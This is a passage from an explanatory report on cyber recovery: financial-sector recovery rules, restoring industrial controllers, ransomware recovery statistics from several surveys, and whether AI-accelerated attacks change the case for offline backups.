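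Firms must also set a recovery point and a recovery time for each function, and check and reconcile their data after a recovery, according to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.12*. The strictest rule applies to central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and the seller in financial trades. Their plans must let them recover all transactions at the time of the disruption and complete settlement on the scheduled date, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 12.3*, so a nightly copy isn't enough on its own.

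### Restoring an industrial site

A programmable logic controller (PLC) holds far less data than a bank's systems, and reloading its program may take minutes, but the harder part is having the right version. Engineers often adjust a controller on site, so the copy on the office server may be two years out of date. They need to save a new copy after every approved change, along with the controller's settings and built-in software, the operator screens, and the engineering software used to load them.

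Before reloading anything, staff should save the altered program and the controller's logs as evidence, even though this delays the repair slightly. The repair at the Polish heating plant erased such evidence.

Some controllers can't be reprogrammed after an attack. In Forescout's laboratory test, a failed attack left a PLC permanently unusable. A plant in that position needs a spare that works with the old program, which can be hard to find if the manufacturer no longer supports that model. Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, expects a glut of software and firmware that vendors no longer support. In the trade magazine POWER, he recommends routinely saving copies of systems in a known safe condition in case other defenses fail. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest because it sells power equipment and security services, but government agencies give operators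 similar advice.

Manual operation, as at Minot, keeps a service going while staff repair the controls. A larger system may need more people than its owner expects. Plymouth, Minnesota, had compromised controllers at 16 sites. If each site needed a visit every four hours, and each visit took half an hour including the drive (both figures are invented), every round would take eight hours of work. The city would need two people on duty at all times, or six over three shifts, plus cover for days off. A practice run would show how many people are needed, whether the hand valves still turn, and whether anyone remembers the safe order for starting the pumps.

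The National Police Agency found that only about 18% of the ransomware victims it surveyed had a continuity plan for cyberattacks. It notes that plans written for earthquakes don't work well for cyberattacks, because the damage and the repair work are different.

Backups restore information but can't undo physical damage, so physical safeguards have to work before the harm occurs. A copy of the controller's program would have done little to help the Israeli food company after it lost its compressors, and part of the program would have needed rewriting for the different machines the company had to install. A backup also can't recover the refrigerant that escaped, untreated water that people have drunk or money that a thief has withdrawn.

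### How often recovery works

A leaflet from Japan's Saitama Prefectural Police cites National Police Agency data for the first half of 2025. About 95% of the victim companies had backups, but only about 15% restored their data, mainly because the attackers had encrypted the backups too. The data covers victims that reported to the police, who may have suffered worse attacks than most.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) looks more encouraging. It surveyed 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it, up from 54% the year before, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Since 2% recovered nothing, at least 16% must have done both.

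These results conflict less than they appear to. Sophos counted any use of backups, so a company that restored half its files and paid for the rest would count. Surveys that ask about full recovery get much lower figures. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* reports that the backup vendor Veeam found organisations recovered 72% of the affected data on average, and only 28% recovered all of it. BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low* (2025) reports an OpenText survey in which 15% of victims recovered everything, though 95% of all respondents were confident that they could. All three companies sell security or backup products and benefit when customers are worried, although Sophos published the more optimistic figure.

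Estimates of how often attackers reach backups vary even more. Elastio cites Sophos research, probably from 2024, in which 94% of ransomware victims said that attackers had tried to compromise their backups and 57% of the attempts succeeded, so about 54% of victims had compromised backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Recovery Takes 20 Days for the Typical Victim, Report Finds* (2026) summarises a November report by Rubrik, which saw attackers try to log in to the backup management console in at least 7% of its recovery cases. That figure covers only one route, as attackers can also delete backup files directly from the storage.

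None of these figures separate offline backups from connected ones. They are good evidence that attackers often destroy the backups they can reach, but only indirect evidence that offline copies survive.

Recovery takes far longer than copying the data. Sophos found that 16% of victims recovered within a day, 55% within a week and 83% within a month. In Rubrik's cases, the median recovery took 20 days, and 28% took more than six weeks. Rubrik observed the recoveries it measured, whereas Sophos relied on people's memories, and the two may also define a complete recovery differently.

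In a December report on enterprises, Sophos found that the largest took the longest to recover, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). Absolute Security, another vendor, surveyed 750 security chiefs at companies with more than 5,000 employees. Among those whose computers had been disabled by an attack, none recovered within a day and nearly 20% needed two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *When ransomware hits, confidence doesn’t restore endpoints* (2026).

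Recovery may be getting slower in Japan. Just over half of the victims in the National Police Agency's 2025 survey recovered within a month. Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026) reports that recovery took more than a month in more than half of the cases in the first half of 2026.

### Whether faster attacks change the value of backups

Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026) ("Analysis of threat trends in the first half of 2026") uses the JADEPUFFER attack to argue that by the time people recognise such an attack, it is probably too late to respond. The company sells automated defences, but if it is right, its argument also supports keeping offline backups, because an attack's speed makes no difference to a disk that is already disconnected.

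Attack speed matters more for connected backups, because staff who notice a slow attack may have time to disconnect them. But the Tochigi police describe attackers who break in after a company closes on Friday and finish encrypting by Monday morning. A company with nobody on duty over the weekend would fare no worse if an AI agent did the same work in an hour.

A fast attack may make recovery slightly easier. If the agent breaks in and deletes the database on the same afternoon, the previous night's backup is probably clean, whereas a patient human intruder may have contaminated weeks of backups. This doesn't apply if the agent silently alters records, because the delay before discovery then depends on how soon somebody checks them.

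AI seems mainly to affect how often organisations need their backups. If an offline backup costs £50,000 a year and would save £2 million in a destructive attack (invented figures), it pays for itself once the yearly chance of such an attack exceeds 2.5%. At 1%, the average saving is £20,000 a year, and at 5% it is £100,000. A cautious finance director might reject the backup at 1% but would be foolish to do so at 5%, even though it works equally well in both cases.

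There is still little evidence that attacks have become much more frequent. Japanese police confirmed 123 ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, a record but only seven more than a year earlier. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* cites a report's conclusion that fully autonomous attacks are not yet causing financially motivated incidents on a large scale, though AI is shortening attacks and helping amateurs.

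The value of backups also depends on the criminals' method, because backups do not help against a threat to publish stolen data. *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), by Coveware, which handles ransomware cases for victims, reports disappointing returns for groups that copied one gang's mass data thefts. Coveware also found that the median ransom payment fell by 7% in early 2026, which its *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) attributes partly to better backups at small and medium-sized organisations. If theft pays less, some attackers may return to encryption, and more victims would need their backups. In Sophos' survey, the share of attacks that encrypted data had already risen from 50% to 56%.

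More frequent attacks could also lengthen recovery. Simonovich describes the mismatch between attack and recovery times as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". If AI agents let attackers attack 50 utilities in a week, all 50 may need the same few specialists and the same discontinued controller. An operator with a tested offline backup and a spare controller would not have to wait for either.
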